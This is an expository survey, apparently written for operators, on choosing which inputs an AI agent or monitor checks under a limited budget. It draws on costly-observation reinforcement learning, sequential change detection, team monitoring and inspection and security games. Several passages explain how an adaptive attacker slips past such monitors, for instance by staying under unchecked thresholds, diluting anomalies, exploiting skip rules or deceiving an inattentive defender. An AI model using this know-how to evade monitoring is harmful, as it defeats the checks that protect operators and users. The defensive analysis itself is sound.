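When this holds, the agent should go ahead without checking. Suppose attention costs $10 per nat, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and each false alarm costs $2, the agent should not check any input with less than about $52 at stake. If attacks are ten times rarer, the threshold rises to about $75.

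So low stakes and rarity both reduce attention. Stability does too, because people pay more attention to things they are less certain about. A settings file that has been correct every day for a year would get less attention than an error log that changes every hour, even though an attacker might prefer to alter the settings file. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people prepare too little for financial crises and pandemics.

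Sources can also differ in how much attention they take. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) gave a simulated manager a separate penalty for attending to each kind of information about its employees. The employees adjusted their effort according to what the manager ignored.

However, mutual information is a doubtful measure of what an automated check costs. At $10 per nat, becoming certain whether an input is malicious costs 8 cents if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and $6.93 if it is even, because there is less uncertainty to remove in the first case. But a monitor that reads a whole web page processes the same number of tokens in both cases. The theory also doesn't explain why models given long inputs overlooked the problem they had to solve. That failure reflects a limit on ability, since a rational choice of what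 to ignore would not have excluded the problem. Applications to language models are still few. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) uses the theory to define a measure of safety, not to choose what an agent should check.

### When every look costs something

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and a check made now can improve several later ones. Researchers have studied this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Normally the program sees the result of each action for free. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, charged for it. At each step their agent chose an action and also whether to pay to see the result. If it didn't pay, it estimated the result from past experience. Its goal was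 to maximise the costed return,

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ))],

where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, C(mₜ) is the price of looking (zero if the agent doesn't look), and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple corridor where every action worked as intended, the agent needed fewer than 30 attempts to replace all its observations with estimates. On a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, it ended up taking 18.5 steps per attempt and looking 10.5 times, while a standard method that looks after every step took 14 steps. In a taxi game, the agent took 15.3 steps and looked 12.1 times, while the standard method took 14.8 steps. On the lake, the agent therefore looked 3.5 fewer times but took 4.5 more steps, so it did worse overall if an extra step is a bigger drawback than an extra look.

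In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found a more serious fault in the 2020 algorithm. The algorithm keeps separate estimates of the value of acting and looking and the value of acting without looking. After each step it updates both with the same reward, but subtracts a penalty for looking from the first. Not looking always ends up with the higher estimate, so the agent eventually stops looking, even where the results of its actions are unpredictable and looking would gain it more reward than the penalty takes away.

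Their alternative is the act-then-measure heuristic. The agent first chooses its action as if it will know for certain where it is at the next step. Then it decides whether to look, using what Krale and colleagues call the measuring value:

MV = −c + γ Σₛ b(s) · [V(best action in s) − V(action chosen blind)],

where b(s) is the probability of ending up in state s and V is the expected future reward of taking the action in that state. Suppose one action is right in 80% of cases and another in the remaining 20%, and the right action earns 1. An agent that doesn't look takes the first action and earns 0.8 on average. If it looks, it always chooses correctly and earns 1 − c. Ignoring the discount γ, the measuring value is 0.2 − c, so a look is worth buying at any price up to 0.2.

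Krale and colleagues tested this in a small environment with the same odds, where an agent that looks and finds itself in the wrong place can go back and try again. It needs 1.25 looks on average, so looking is worthwhile if each look deducts less than 0.16 from the score. With a deduction of 0.10, the better of two versions of their algorithm looked 1.14 times per attempt and scored 0.86, while the 2020 algorithm never looked and scored 0.80. On a small frozen lake where each move had an even chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, the two new versions scored 0.75 and 0.65, against 0.41 for the old algorithm. When moves were fully predictable, every method scored the maximum of 1 without looking, and on the most slippery lake none scored above 0.04. These results are averages of five runs. In the small environment, all the methods stopped looking at some deduction levels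 where looking would still have raised their scores.

Using the heuristic can leave the agent worse off by at most the effort of looking at every step. The worst case arises because the agent chooses an action before it considers how much effort checking the result would take. Suppose an agent can repair the reporting program with a forum user's script or with a slightly slower procedure from the manufacturer. If it chooses the script first and then decides whether to check it, it never considers that the manufacturer's procedure might need no check.

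An agent can sometimes halve its observations and still succeed at its task. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2022) gave standard algorithms a memory of the last observation and a flag that shows when it is out of date. With observation penalties anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, an agent balancing a pole on a cart learned to look only at every other step, and it still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. In a spacecraft landing game, the agent looked at every step at the start, every other step in the middle and hardly at all near the ground.

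In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) let the agent decide how long to go without looking. It chooses an action and how many times to repeat it, then looks after the last repetition. They compared this agent with one that makes a new decision at every step. The table shows each agent's ratio of steps without a look to steps with one.

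| Task | Multi-step agent | One-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1.27 | 0.37 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1.56 | 0.33 |

The one-step agent looked less often on the jointed arm, but this was no advantage. Once it expected to succeed, it stopped looking for the rest of the attempt, and it took much longer to reach the goal when it was wrong. In the video game Pong, it stopped looking once it expected to win the point. This could save more looks than the multi-step agent saved, but the one-step agent usually lost the point if its prediction was wrong. The multi-step agent couldn't stop looking altogether, because every sequence of repeated actions ended with a look. The spacecraft results also show a danger in rewarding an agent for not looking. The one-step agent landed successfully less often but earned a slightly higher total reward,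 because it stayed in the air longer and collected more of the bonuses given for each step without an observation.

In all these experiments, an observation returns the true state of the environment, and nobody benefits when the agent stops looking. An AI agent can't count on either condition when it checks its inputs. A web page may show the same false statement when the agent opens it again, and an attacker can lie again in answer to a follow-up question.

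### Language models that weigh the cost

Most language-model agents don't make this calculation. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates whether a model needs a tool, whether the tool would help, and whether the help justifies the resources it uses. It finds that models often don't make the best choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that prompting and explicit reasoning give only limited control over these decisions. It describes a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether a call is necessary.

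In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model apply Howard's method to questions it might ask its user. The model lists what the user could mean and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it simulates the answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one and works out how much better its final choice would be. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise it acts. In one test, the model earned a reward of 1 for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease. It asked more questions about the diseases, although the penalty per question was the same for both.

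The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. It was still asking questions that weren't useful enough to justify the penalty. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diseases, where more was at stake, than for animals. The calculation also requires several model calls for each possible question, which the fixed penalty doesn't include. Those extra calls may be reasonable before interrupting a person, but they make little sense before a check that costs one cent.

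Measuring how much a question reduces uncertainty is simpler than measuring how much its answer would improve the decision. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a method that weighs the expected information from each source against its cost. In simulations, the method gathered more relevant information at lower cost. But a source can greatly reduce uncertainty about something that doesn't affect the decision.

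*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models struggle with the reasoning or with knowing the probabilities. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can guess at once, or open boxes first and lose part of the prize each time. Without knowing how likely each box was to hold the prize, it followed the best policy in 23% of games. When the researchers supplied the probabilities, it did so in 94%. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, supplying the probabilities hardly helped, and the model followed the best policy in 20% of games.

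Real tasks don't come with the probabilities, and the model estimated them poorly. On factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. A correction fitted to earlier questions reduced the gap to 3 points. The model had to decide whether to look up each answer, and each lookup reduced the reward by an amount that varied from question to question. It earned an average reward of 0.293 with the corrected estimates and 0.283 without them. Looking up every answer earned 0.213, less than the 0.226 from looking up none, even though it raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%.

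Training on rewards alone didn't teach the model to weigh the penalty for checking either. In a task where it had to read files in an unknown format, the trained model always tested the format before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. When it was also given estimated probabilities during training, the model adjusted its testing to the penalty, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The gains on both realistic tasks are small, but they suggest that an operator can improve an agent's decisions about checking by giving it good probability estimates, without teaching it decision theory.

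### The probability is a guess

Estimating q well requires data on how often inputs are malicious, and an agent collects little of it by acting. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that, for tool calls in general, a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, never both. An agent that skips a check and sees no harm can't tell whether the input was harmless or the harm hasn't appeared yet.

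A rough guess at the share of malicious invoices is often enough. With the earlier figures, checking a $5,000 invoice is worthwhile if more than one in 150,000 is malicious, so an estimate of one in 1,000 could be 100 times too high without changing the decision. For a $50 invoice the break-even rate is one in 1,500, so lowering the estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would mean the check is no longer worth its cost.

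An attacker can make a correct estimate wrong. If the agent pays invoices under $33 unchecked, a fraudster who learns this can send $30 invoices. If one in 100 invoices of that size became malicious, checking each one would be worth 24 cents. But the operator's estimate dates from when small invoices were mostly honest, and nothing corrects it because nobody checks them now. Statistical tests that detect changes in a stream can't help with cases that are never checked. The attacker can also disguise the attack so that the check catches fewer cases, which lowers r while the operator keeps using the old figure.

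Krale and colleagues' algorithm avoids part of this problem by looking both when the result could improve the next action and the first 20 times it tries an action in a given state, to learn what usually happens. Twenty looks may be enough in a game with fixed rules, but they may not be enough for invoices, because a dishonest supplier can send 20 honest ones before a false one.

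## Detecting trouble from few observations

An operator may only want a monitor to determine whether a log as a whole shows signs of an attack. Evidence from separate entries adds up, so checking a small part of the log can be enough. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald worked out how a factory inspector could judge a batch of goods from as few items as possible.

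### Wald's sequential test

Suppose anomalies, such as failed logins, make up 1% of a log's entries in normal times and 20% during an attack. In Wald's test the monitor reads one entry at a time and gives each a score:

score = ln(P(entry | attack) / P(entry | normal)).

An anomaly is 20 times as likely during an attack, so it scores ln 20 ≈ 3.00. A normal entry is less likely during an attack (80% versus 99% otherwise), so it scores ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ −0.21. The monitor adds up the scores, raises the alarm when the sum reaches ln((1 − m)/f), and clears the log when the sum falls to ln(m/(1 − f)). Here m is the miss rate and f the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. With both set at 1%, the limits are 4.60 and −4.60.

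Two anomalies in a row bring the sum to 5.99 and raise the alarm. Two anomalies with up to six normal entries before or between them also raise it. About 22 normal entries in a row clear the log. On average, the monitor reads about 26 entries of a normal log and 13 of a log under attack, whereas a test that fixes the number of entries in advance needs 39 to keep both error rates within 1%. If the monitor picks entries at random, the length of the log hardly matters, and 26 entries are enough on average whether the log has a thousand or a million. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

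The calculation assumes that entries are independent, which real log entries often aren't. A broken script that fails to log in twice within a second would raise the alarm by itself. The test also depends on the attack looking as expected. If an attacker keeps anomalies down to 5% of entries, each entry lowers the sum by about 0.05 on average, and the test will usually clear the log. The sum tends to rise only when anomalies exceed about 6.6% of entries.

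### Watching for a change

A verdict from Wald's test covers only the period the monitor has sampled, and an attack may begin an hour later. To detect a change, the monitor can keep adding up scores but never let the sum fall below zero. Otherwise a long quiet period would push the sum so far down that an attack would take a long time to bring it back up. E. S. Page proposed this method, known as CuSum (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954:

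Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score of entry n).

The monitor raises the alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. As Halme and Koivunen (2026) report in their review, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, the average number of entries before a false alarm is then at least eᵇ. They also report that when false alarms are rare, the delay in detecting an attack is roughly b divided by the average score of an entry during the attack. That average score is 0.43 in the log example.

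To limit false alarms to at most one in 10,000 entries on average, the operator sets b to 9.21, and the delay is about 21.5 entries. To limit them to at most one in a million, the operator sets b to 13.82, and the delay is about 32.2 entries. The operator can therefore make false alarms a hundred times rarer by waiting for about 11 more entries. An operator checking a single input can't reduce false alarms this way, because there are no further entries to wait for.

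CuSum still reads every entry. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, changed it so that the monitor can skip some. Their version lets the sum fall below zero. The monitor then skips entries, adding a fixed amount to the sum for each one, until the sum returns to zero. In the log example, suppose that amount is 0.054. A normal entry takes the sum from 0 to −0.21, so the monitor skips the next four entries. An anomaly takes the sum from 0 to 3.00, so the monitor reads at least the next 15 entries. Overall, it reads a little over a fifth of a normal log.

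Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated a noisy signal whose average rose by three quarters of a standard deviation. Reading half of the samples delayed detection only slightly, and reading a quarter delayed it by about six time steps. The extra delay did not change when they made false alarms rarer. Detection was considerably slower when they chose half of the samples by coin toss, since a coin toss is just as likely to skip a sample after a suspicious reading as after a reassuring one. For a related method that assumes some knowledge of when changes happen, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports delays within 10% of those from reading every observation, even when the method skips more than half of them.

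The pauses need a maximum length. Banerjee and Veeravalli show that without one the worst-case delay is infinite, because a very reassuring observation just before the change can cause a pause of any length. In the log example, a normal entry never leads to more than four skips. But a monitor that scores whole web pages might pause for a long time after a page that looks very safe, and an attacker could supply that page. An opponent who knows the rule can also predict these pauses more easily than skips decided by coin tosses.

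### Choosing among several streams

An operator may have 20 servers, each with its own log, and a monitor that can read only one log at a time. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule that Dragalin proposed for this case. The monitor reads one log until its CuSum reaches the alarm threshold or returns to zero. If it returns to zero, the monitor moves to the next log. With the numbers from the log example, the monitor reads one entry per server until it finds an anomaly, then reads at least 15 more entries from that server.

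This rule is asymptotically optimal, which means that its delay compares well with the best possible as false alarms become extremely rare. That guarantee leaves out the time spent searching for the first anomaly, which can be most of the delay with ordinary settings. If one of the 20 servers is under attack, each visit to it has a 20% chance of finding an anomaly. The monitor therefore needs five visits to that server on average, or about 100 readings across all the servers, before it finds one. The search takes the same time however rare false alarms have to be, while the rest of the delay grows, so the search becomes a negligible share of the delay in the limit.

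*Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) sets out the more general problem, in which the monitor can observe q of K streams at each step. A monitor that always reads the q streams with the highest sums may stay with a few of them for a long time. Researchers prevent this by adding a small amount to the sum of every unread stream at each step, so that neglected streams are eventually read. Halme and Koivunen note that finding the best amount is difficult, though small amounts have done better in experiments than none. Another option is Thompson sampling, in which the monitor estimates the probability that each stream has already changed and picks streams at random according to those probabilities.

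Most of these rules need a description of what an attack looks like. Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, present a rule that needs a much less detailed one. It applies when the average of one stream shifts by an unknown amount and the monitor can read only one stream at a time. Under the rule, the monitor sometimes switches streams at random, but less often over time. They prove that the detection delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, without assuming a minimum size for the shift. A very small shift would still take a long time to detect.

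### Skipping without losing any verdicts

The methods so far accept some delay or errors in return for reading less. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) studies how much a monitor can skip and still reach every verdict it would reach by reading everything. It models the monitored program as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The program sends the monitor a symbol at each move, and a separate set of rules defines which sequences of symbols are faulty. After each observation, the monitor answers "yes", "no" or "skip the next k symbols". The aim is to minimise the expected number of observations without missing any of those verdicts.

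No algorithm can compute the minimum in general. Grigore and Kiefer prove that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a suitable monitor exists that needs fewer than three observations on average. Such an algorithm could also determine whether some input makes a given randomised machine accept with a probability above one half, which is known to be impossible. The problem is hard because different states can produce the same symbol. The monitor therefore has to track every state the program could be in, and what it can safely skip depends on how that set of states changes.

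The problem becomes manageable when each symbol reveals the program's state. Suppose a program opens a file and then takes one of two branches, one correct and one faulty. Each branch has three steps with their own symbols, and both end with the same symbol. The monitor can skip the opening and the first two steps of the branch, but it must observe the third because after that it can no longer tell which branch the program took. In this approach, which Grigore and Kiefer call procrastination, the monitor always skips as many symbols as it can without risking its ability to reach a verdict. They prove that the approach is optimal, or as close to optimal as one likes, and that an algorithm can find the right number of skips in a reasonable time. The monitor doesn't need the exact probabilities of the program's moves, because the number of skips depends only on which moves are possible.

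The researchers tested the method on 11 popular open-source Java projects, using the rule that a program must not request the next item in a list twice without checking in between that there is one. In more than 90% of cases, analysing the code in advance settled the question, so the monitor had nothing to observe. In the remaining cases, the monitor needed about half as many observations as one that read everything until it reached a verdict. The median for each project was between 41% and 66%. These figures were calculated from randomly drawn probabilities for the programs' moves, and the researchers didn't measure the running time saved.

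An operator could use this method for rules about the order of an agent's own actions, such as scanning a downloaded script before running it, because the agent's software produces those events and can give each one a distinct name. The method wouldn't work for the content of web pages or emails, because an agent can't tell from a page whether someone has tampered with the server it came from, and attackers don't choose their moves with fixed probabilities.

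### Which members of a team to watch

Each agent in a team could watch all the others, but the amount of watching grows quickly with the size of the team. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, call the question of how much is necessary the monitoring selectivity problem. They encountered it while working on simulated helicopter pilots for battlefield training. In one run, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a certain point, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the point, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. None of the three noticed the failure, although human observers usually spotted such failures quickly.

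The helicopters could have watched each other, but the same behaviour can fit more than one plan. The scout, for instance, flies forward whether or not it has noticed the point. Kaminka and Tambe had one attacker monitor the team in all eight combinations of helicopters noticing or missing the point. In six of these, the helicopters were following different plans. When the monitor interpreted ambiguous behaviour as agreement, it detected four of the six failures and raised no false alarms. When it interpreted ambiguous behaviour as disagreement, it detected all six but also raised false alarms in the two cases where the team agreed. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on how much the team seems to agree lets a single monitor avoid both kinds of error.

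Having every member monitor the others solved the problem. The scout detected both failures that the attacker had missed, because an attacker visibly lands under one plan and keeps flying under the other. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent whose visible behaviour differs between two plans a key agent for those plans. They proved that if every pair of plans has a key agent, and all members watch the key agents and assume agreement when in doubt, then at least one member will detect any disagreement and nobody will raise a false alarm. The proof assumes that the true plan is always among the explanations an observer considers. In the helicopter team, however, each of the three members was a key agent for some pair of plans, so the theorem didn't reduce the number of helicopters to watch.

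The idea of a key agent helps in choosing what to monitor in a team of AI agents. In the sales-report example, the second agent sends back a summary whether or not it has checked the database, so a monitor could tell if it had checked by watching its database queries, but not by watching its replies. But the theorem covers only disagreement between members. When all three helicopters missed the point, they agreed with one another, so there was no disagreement to detect. The same would happen if every agent in a team believed the same false web page.

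Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, choose where to monitor by fitting a statistical model to past runs. They adapted a method from manufacturing, where engineers have to decide which stations on a production line need a sensor. They divide a team's run into stages and model how a disturbance at one stage carries over to later ones:

xₖ = Fxₖ₋₁ + Buₖ + Hzₖ + noise.

Here xₖ is the condition of the work at stage k, uₖ is the information supplied to that stage, and zₖ is any fault that enters there. The matrices F, B and H set how strongly each affects the result. A monitor measures the stage's output, not xₖ directly. For a given number of monitors, the method picks the stages whose outputs best distinguish the possible faults, so it avoids placing two monitors where they would show the same thing.

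In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others such as a web surfer and a coder, observing 10% of the stages was enough to locate faults as accurately as observing all of them. On BFCL, a benchmark of sequential tool calls, observing more stages improved accuracy. But in AEGIS, a third collection of runs, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved accuracy, because those outputs had obscured signs of faults elsewhere.

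Matching full observation is a modest achievement because full observation doesn't work very well. In the main tests, the method identified the exact faulty step in 39.3% of Magentic-One runs and 37.5% of BFCL runs. GPT-5.5, reading each run in full, did so in 31.5% and 16.5%. These runs had already failed, so the tests didn't measure whether the method could notice that something was wrong. They also didn't involve attackers, who could target a stage without a monitor.

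### Occasional proof that a reading is genuine

Sensors in modern cars send readings to a controller over a shared network, and an attacker who gets into the network can alter the readings. The sensors can prevent this by adding a message authentication code to their messages, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. But the tags take up space and computing time, and in one common type of car network a message holds only 64 bits of data. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied what happens if only some messages carry a tag.

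The controller keeps an estimate of the car's state, uses it to predict the next reading, and raises an alarm if the prediction and the reading are too far apart. The attacker wants to make the estimate wrong without setting off the alarm. The attack changes the gap between reading and prediction by

Δzₖ = CAΔeₖ₋₁ + aₖ,

where Δeₖ₋₁ is the error that the attacker has already built up in the estimate, CA converts it into an error in the predicted reading, and aₖ is the false amount added to the current reading. If no message carries a tag, the attacker can choose aₖ to cancel most of the first term. The gap then stays small, and in some systems the estimate can drift without limit. In a tagged message aₖ has to be zero, so the error built up so far becomes visible.

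Jovanov and Pajic prove that with occasional tagged readings, either the error stays within a limit or the attack becomes detectable. This holds even if the attacker can alter the messages from every sensor and knows which ones will be tagged. A single tagged reading may not be enough, because it might show a car's position but not its speed. The theorem therefore requires a short series of tagged readings at a time. The length of the series depends on the system. In three case studies on cars, tagging fewer than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control. The possible damage depends on the interval between tagged readings, and *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) uses the longest interval to calculate a limit on how much control can deteriorate.

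The method works because false readings have to be consistent with later true ones. This holds for some of an agent's inputs. If an agent tracks a bank balance through a series of emails, one figure taken directly from the bank will expose an error in any of the earlier ones. But nothing that arrives later has to agree with a forum post or an invoice from a new supplier. A limit on the error is also useful only where small errors do little harm. A controller can tolerate a small error in a car's speed, but a payment to the wrong account does just as much harm when only one digit is wrong.

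### Fifty inputs out of a thousand

Many of an agent's inputs have no such connection to one another, and the simplest way to check only a few of them is to pick at random. Suppose an agent has 1,000 inputs waiting and the budget allows 50 checks. If k of the inputs are malicious, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − C(1000 − k, 50) / C(1000, 50),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The last column of the table gives the number of checks needed to raise that chance to 95%.

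| Malicious inputs among 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |

Random sampling is therefore likely to catch an attack that uses many inputs and likely to miss one that uses a single input. With 50 malicious inputs, 57 checks give the same chance of finding at least one as 950 checks give when there is only one. These methods developed mostly in settings where faults recur. A worn machine keeps producing bad parts and a failed sensor keeps giving bad readings, so a monitor that misses the first sign will get another. For an agent, a single email with a planted instruction may be the whole attack. An attacker who needs only one false invoice to go through can send just one, and 50 random checks will miss it 19 times out of 20.

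The table assumes that a check recognises every malicious input it examines. If checks miss 10% of them, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 malicious inputs falls only from 93% to about 90%, so an imperfect check will still usually detect a campaign. False alarms are a bigger problem. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 50 checks on harmless inputs have a 39% chance of producing at least one flag. One flag is therefore weak evidence of a campaign, and the operator would need to examine the flagged input more closely or check more of the others.

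It also matters whether the agent has already acted on the inputs. If all 1,000 are still waiting, finding a malicious one in the sample can stop the whole campaign. If they arrive one by one and the agent acts on each immediately, checking a random 5% lets an average of 19 malicious inputs through before the first one is checked. The operator can still search the unchecked inputs for the same sender, account number or wording, which takes little computation and will turn up the rest of the campaign if the attacker reused any of them.

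## Random checks against an opponent who adapts

Random checks ignore what an operator knows about where trouble usually occurs. Most of the other methods so far use that knowledge, and they work well as long as trouble keeps occurring in the same places. But an adaptive attacker can find out where the checks go and attack somewhere else, like the fraudster who sends $30 invoices because the agent pays anything under $33 unchecked. Randomness helps against such an attacker if the odds of checking each input are well chosen and the attacker can't see which inputs were picked.

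### Looking in the expected place

In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) designed a defender that follows the theory of rational inattention and an attacker that exploits it. The title adapts a psychology term for failing to notice something obvious because one's attention is elsewhere. Here it means that the defender is wrong about the situation and doesn't find out because it isn't collecting the evidence that would reveal the error.

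The defender can't see the full state of the game. At each step it can afford only some of its sensors, so it tries to choose the ones that minimise

Σₛ H(s) · Δ(s).

H(s) is how uncertain the defender expects to be, after the readings, about whether the game is in state s. It is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when the defender is sure. Δ(s) is the stakes in that state, measured as the difference in expected score between the best and worst actions. If the stakes are 10, a state with an even chance adds 10 to the sum, while a state to which the defender gives a 1% chance adds only 0.81. The rule therefore gives little weight to states the defender already considers unlikely.

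Finding the best set of sensors is too slow in general, so the defender uses a greedy algorithm. It adds the sensor that reduces the sum most, then the next best, until it has used up its budget. Karabag and colleagues prove that if the sum is at most α at every step, the defender's expected loss compared with seeing everything is at most

α / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With α at 0.05, the limit is 0.5 if γ is 0.9 and 5 if γ is 0.99.

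The proof assumes that the defender's beliefs match the true probabilities, and without this assumption the limit is not guaranteed to hold. In one example, the defender is certain that it is in the left of two states when it is in the right one, and its only sensor gives the same reading in both. The sum is 0, so the formula gives a limit of zero loss, but the defender chooses the wrong action at every step and has the largest possible loss.

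An attacker can create such a mistake on purpose. The defender expects the attacker to use the strategy that would be best if both sides could see everything. A deceptive attacker instead works out what the defender believes and will do next, then chooses the move that gives the defender the lowest expected score. Karabag and colleagues prove that, on average, the attacker does at least as well this way as when both sides play their best with full information.

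They tested this on an 11-by-11 grid. The attacker tries to reach the top row as far as possible from the defender, who can only move along that row. At each step the defender can measure either the attacker's height or its horizontal position, and the reading is exactly right 70% of the time. The defender's score is the negative of the final distance between the two, slightly discounted for time.

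| What the defender sees and faces | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Full information | −0.894 |
| One sensor, attacker behaves as expected | −0.958 |
| One sensor, deceptive attacker | −2.876 |

With one sensor, the defender did almost as well as with full information until the attacker changed its behaviour. An attacker that behaves as expected has no reason to move sideways early, because the defender would have time to follow. The defender therefore rarely measured the horizontal position in the first six steps, and the deceptive attacker used those steps to move sideways. By steps 7 to 10, the attacker was often near an edge while the defender believed it was in the middle. Measuring the position didn't help immediately. At step 8 the sensor usually gave the correct position, but the defender dismissed the readings as noise because they didn't fit what it expected.

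The second test used 100 randomly generated games, each with 10 states and 10 sensors. The defender scored better when it weighted uncertainty by the stakes than when it ignored the stakes or picked sensors at random. But the deceptive attacker gained against all of these methods, including random selection. Randomness probably gave so little protection because the attacker in this study knows which readings the defender has received, and because the defender kept interpreting those readings on the assumption that the attacker was behaving normally.

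A real attacker may not know this much but can learn some of it by watching. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) shows how a radar's target can use the radar's responses to estimate what its operator believes and how accurate the radar is. The learning is slow. In one model, halving the variance of the estimate takes eight times as many observations, compared with twice as many for an ordinary estimate. An attacker who can send an agent thousands of emails and see how it reacts may still get enough observations.

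### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied limited checking since the Cold War, when they asked how inspectors could verify an arms-control treaty with only a few visits. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch an inspectee who gains by breaking a rule. Von Stengel writes in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) that the same models now apply to tax audits and fare dodging.

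No fixed pair of choices is stable in such a game. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee obeys the rule and the inspections are a waste. If the inspector then stops, the inspectee starts breaking the rule, so the inspector has to start inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random with particular odds.

Those odds aren't always even. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the inspectee can see whether the inspector comes. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the day, the inspectee should wait. Half the time, the inspector comes on the first day, and the inspectee can safely break the rule on the second. Otherwise, the inspectee knows the inspector will come on the second day, so it obeys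 and gains nothing. Its average gain from waiting is 1/2. If the inspector instead comes on the first day with probability 1/3, the inspectee gains only 1/3 on average, whether it breaks the rule on the first day or waits.

Von Stengel gives the general solution for n periods, m inspections and a penalty of b times the gain. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σᵢ C(n, i) · bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m.

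With ten periods, two inspections and a penalty equal to the gain, p is 17.9%, slightly less than the 20% that spreading the inspections evenly would give. The inspector holds back a little because an inspectee who sees the inspections run out can then commit violations without being caught. An agent with a daily checking budget has the same weakness if an attacker can tell when the budget has run out. An inspector usually can't know how many violations have already succeeded, but the formula doesn't require that number.

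The inspector can also benefit from announcing the odds of an inspection. In a version of the game where a detected violation is bad for both sides, von Stengel shows that the inspector does better by committing in advance to the same random schedule it would otherwise use. The inspectee then obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes violate the rule.

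### Setting the odds by what is at stake

A Stackelberg security game applies this kind of commitment to several targets at once. The defender first commits to the odds of protecting each target. The attacker sees these odds, but not which targets the draw selected, and then chooses where to attack. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) reports that the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to schedule patrols, and that the models have saved the US government over $100 million.

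Suppose an agent reads two sources and has time to check only one. An attack on the first would do 10 units of damage, and an attack on the second would do 2. The attacker can attack only one source, and checking a source always catches an attack on it.

| Policy | Average loss if the first is attacked | Average loss if the second is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the first | 0 | 2 |
| Check each half the time | 5 | 1 |
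| Check the first with probability 5/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

An attacker who knows the policy picks the larger loss in each row. Always checking the first source therefore loses 2, and an even split loses 5, so badly chosen odds are worse than no randomness at all. The best odds make both sources equally attractive to the attacker:

(1 − p) × 10 = p × 2, which gives p = 5/6 and a loss of 1.67.

If the check missed 10% of attacks, the best probability would rise to about 0.91 and the loss to 1.83.

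The calculation also shows which sources need no checks. Suppose the agent reads a third source, and an attack on it would cause a loss of only 1. The attacker already expects 1.67 from attacking either of the others, so the agent can leave the third unchecked without attracting an attack. But this holds only if the attacker chooses a single target. If the attacker can hit a hundred such sources at once, leaving them all unchecked could lead to a loss of 100.

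Random checks help only while the opponent can't see which inputs the agent has picked. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare an attacker who sees where a defender has placed its sensors with one who knows only the probability of each placement. An attacker who sees the placement can pick the route with the least chance of detection each time. An agent might reveal which inputs it checks by replying to them more slowly.

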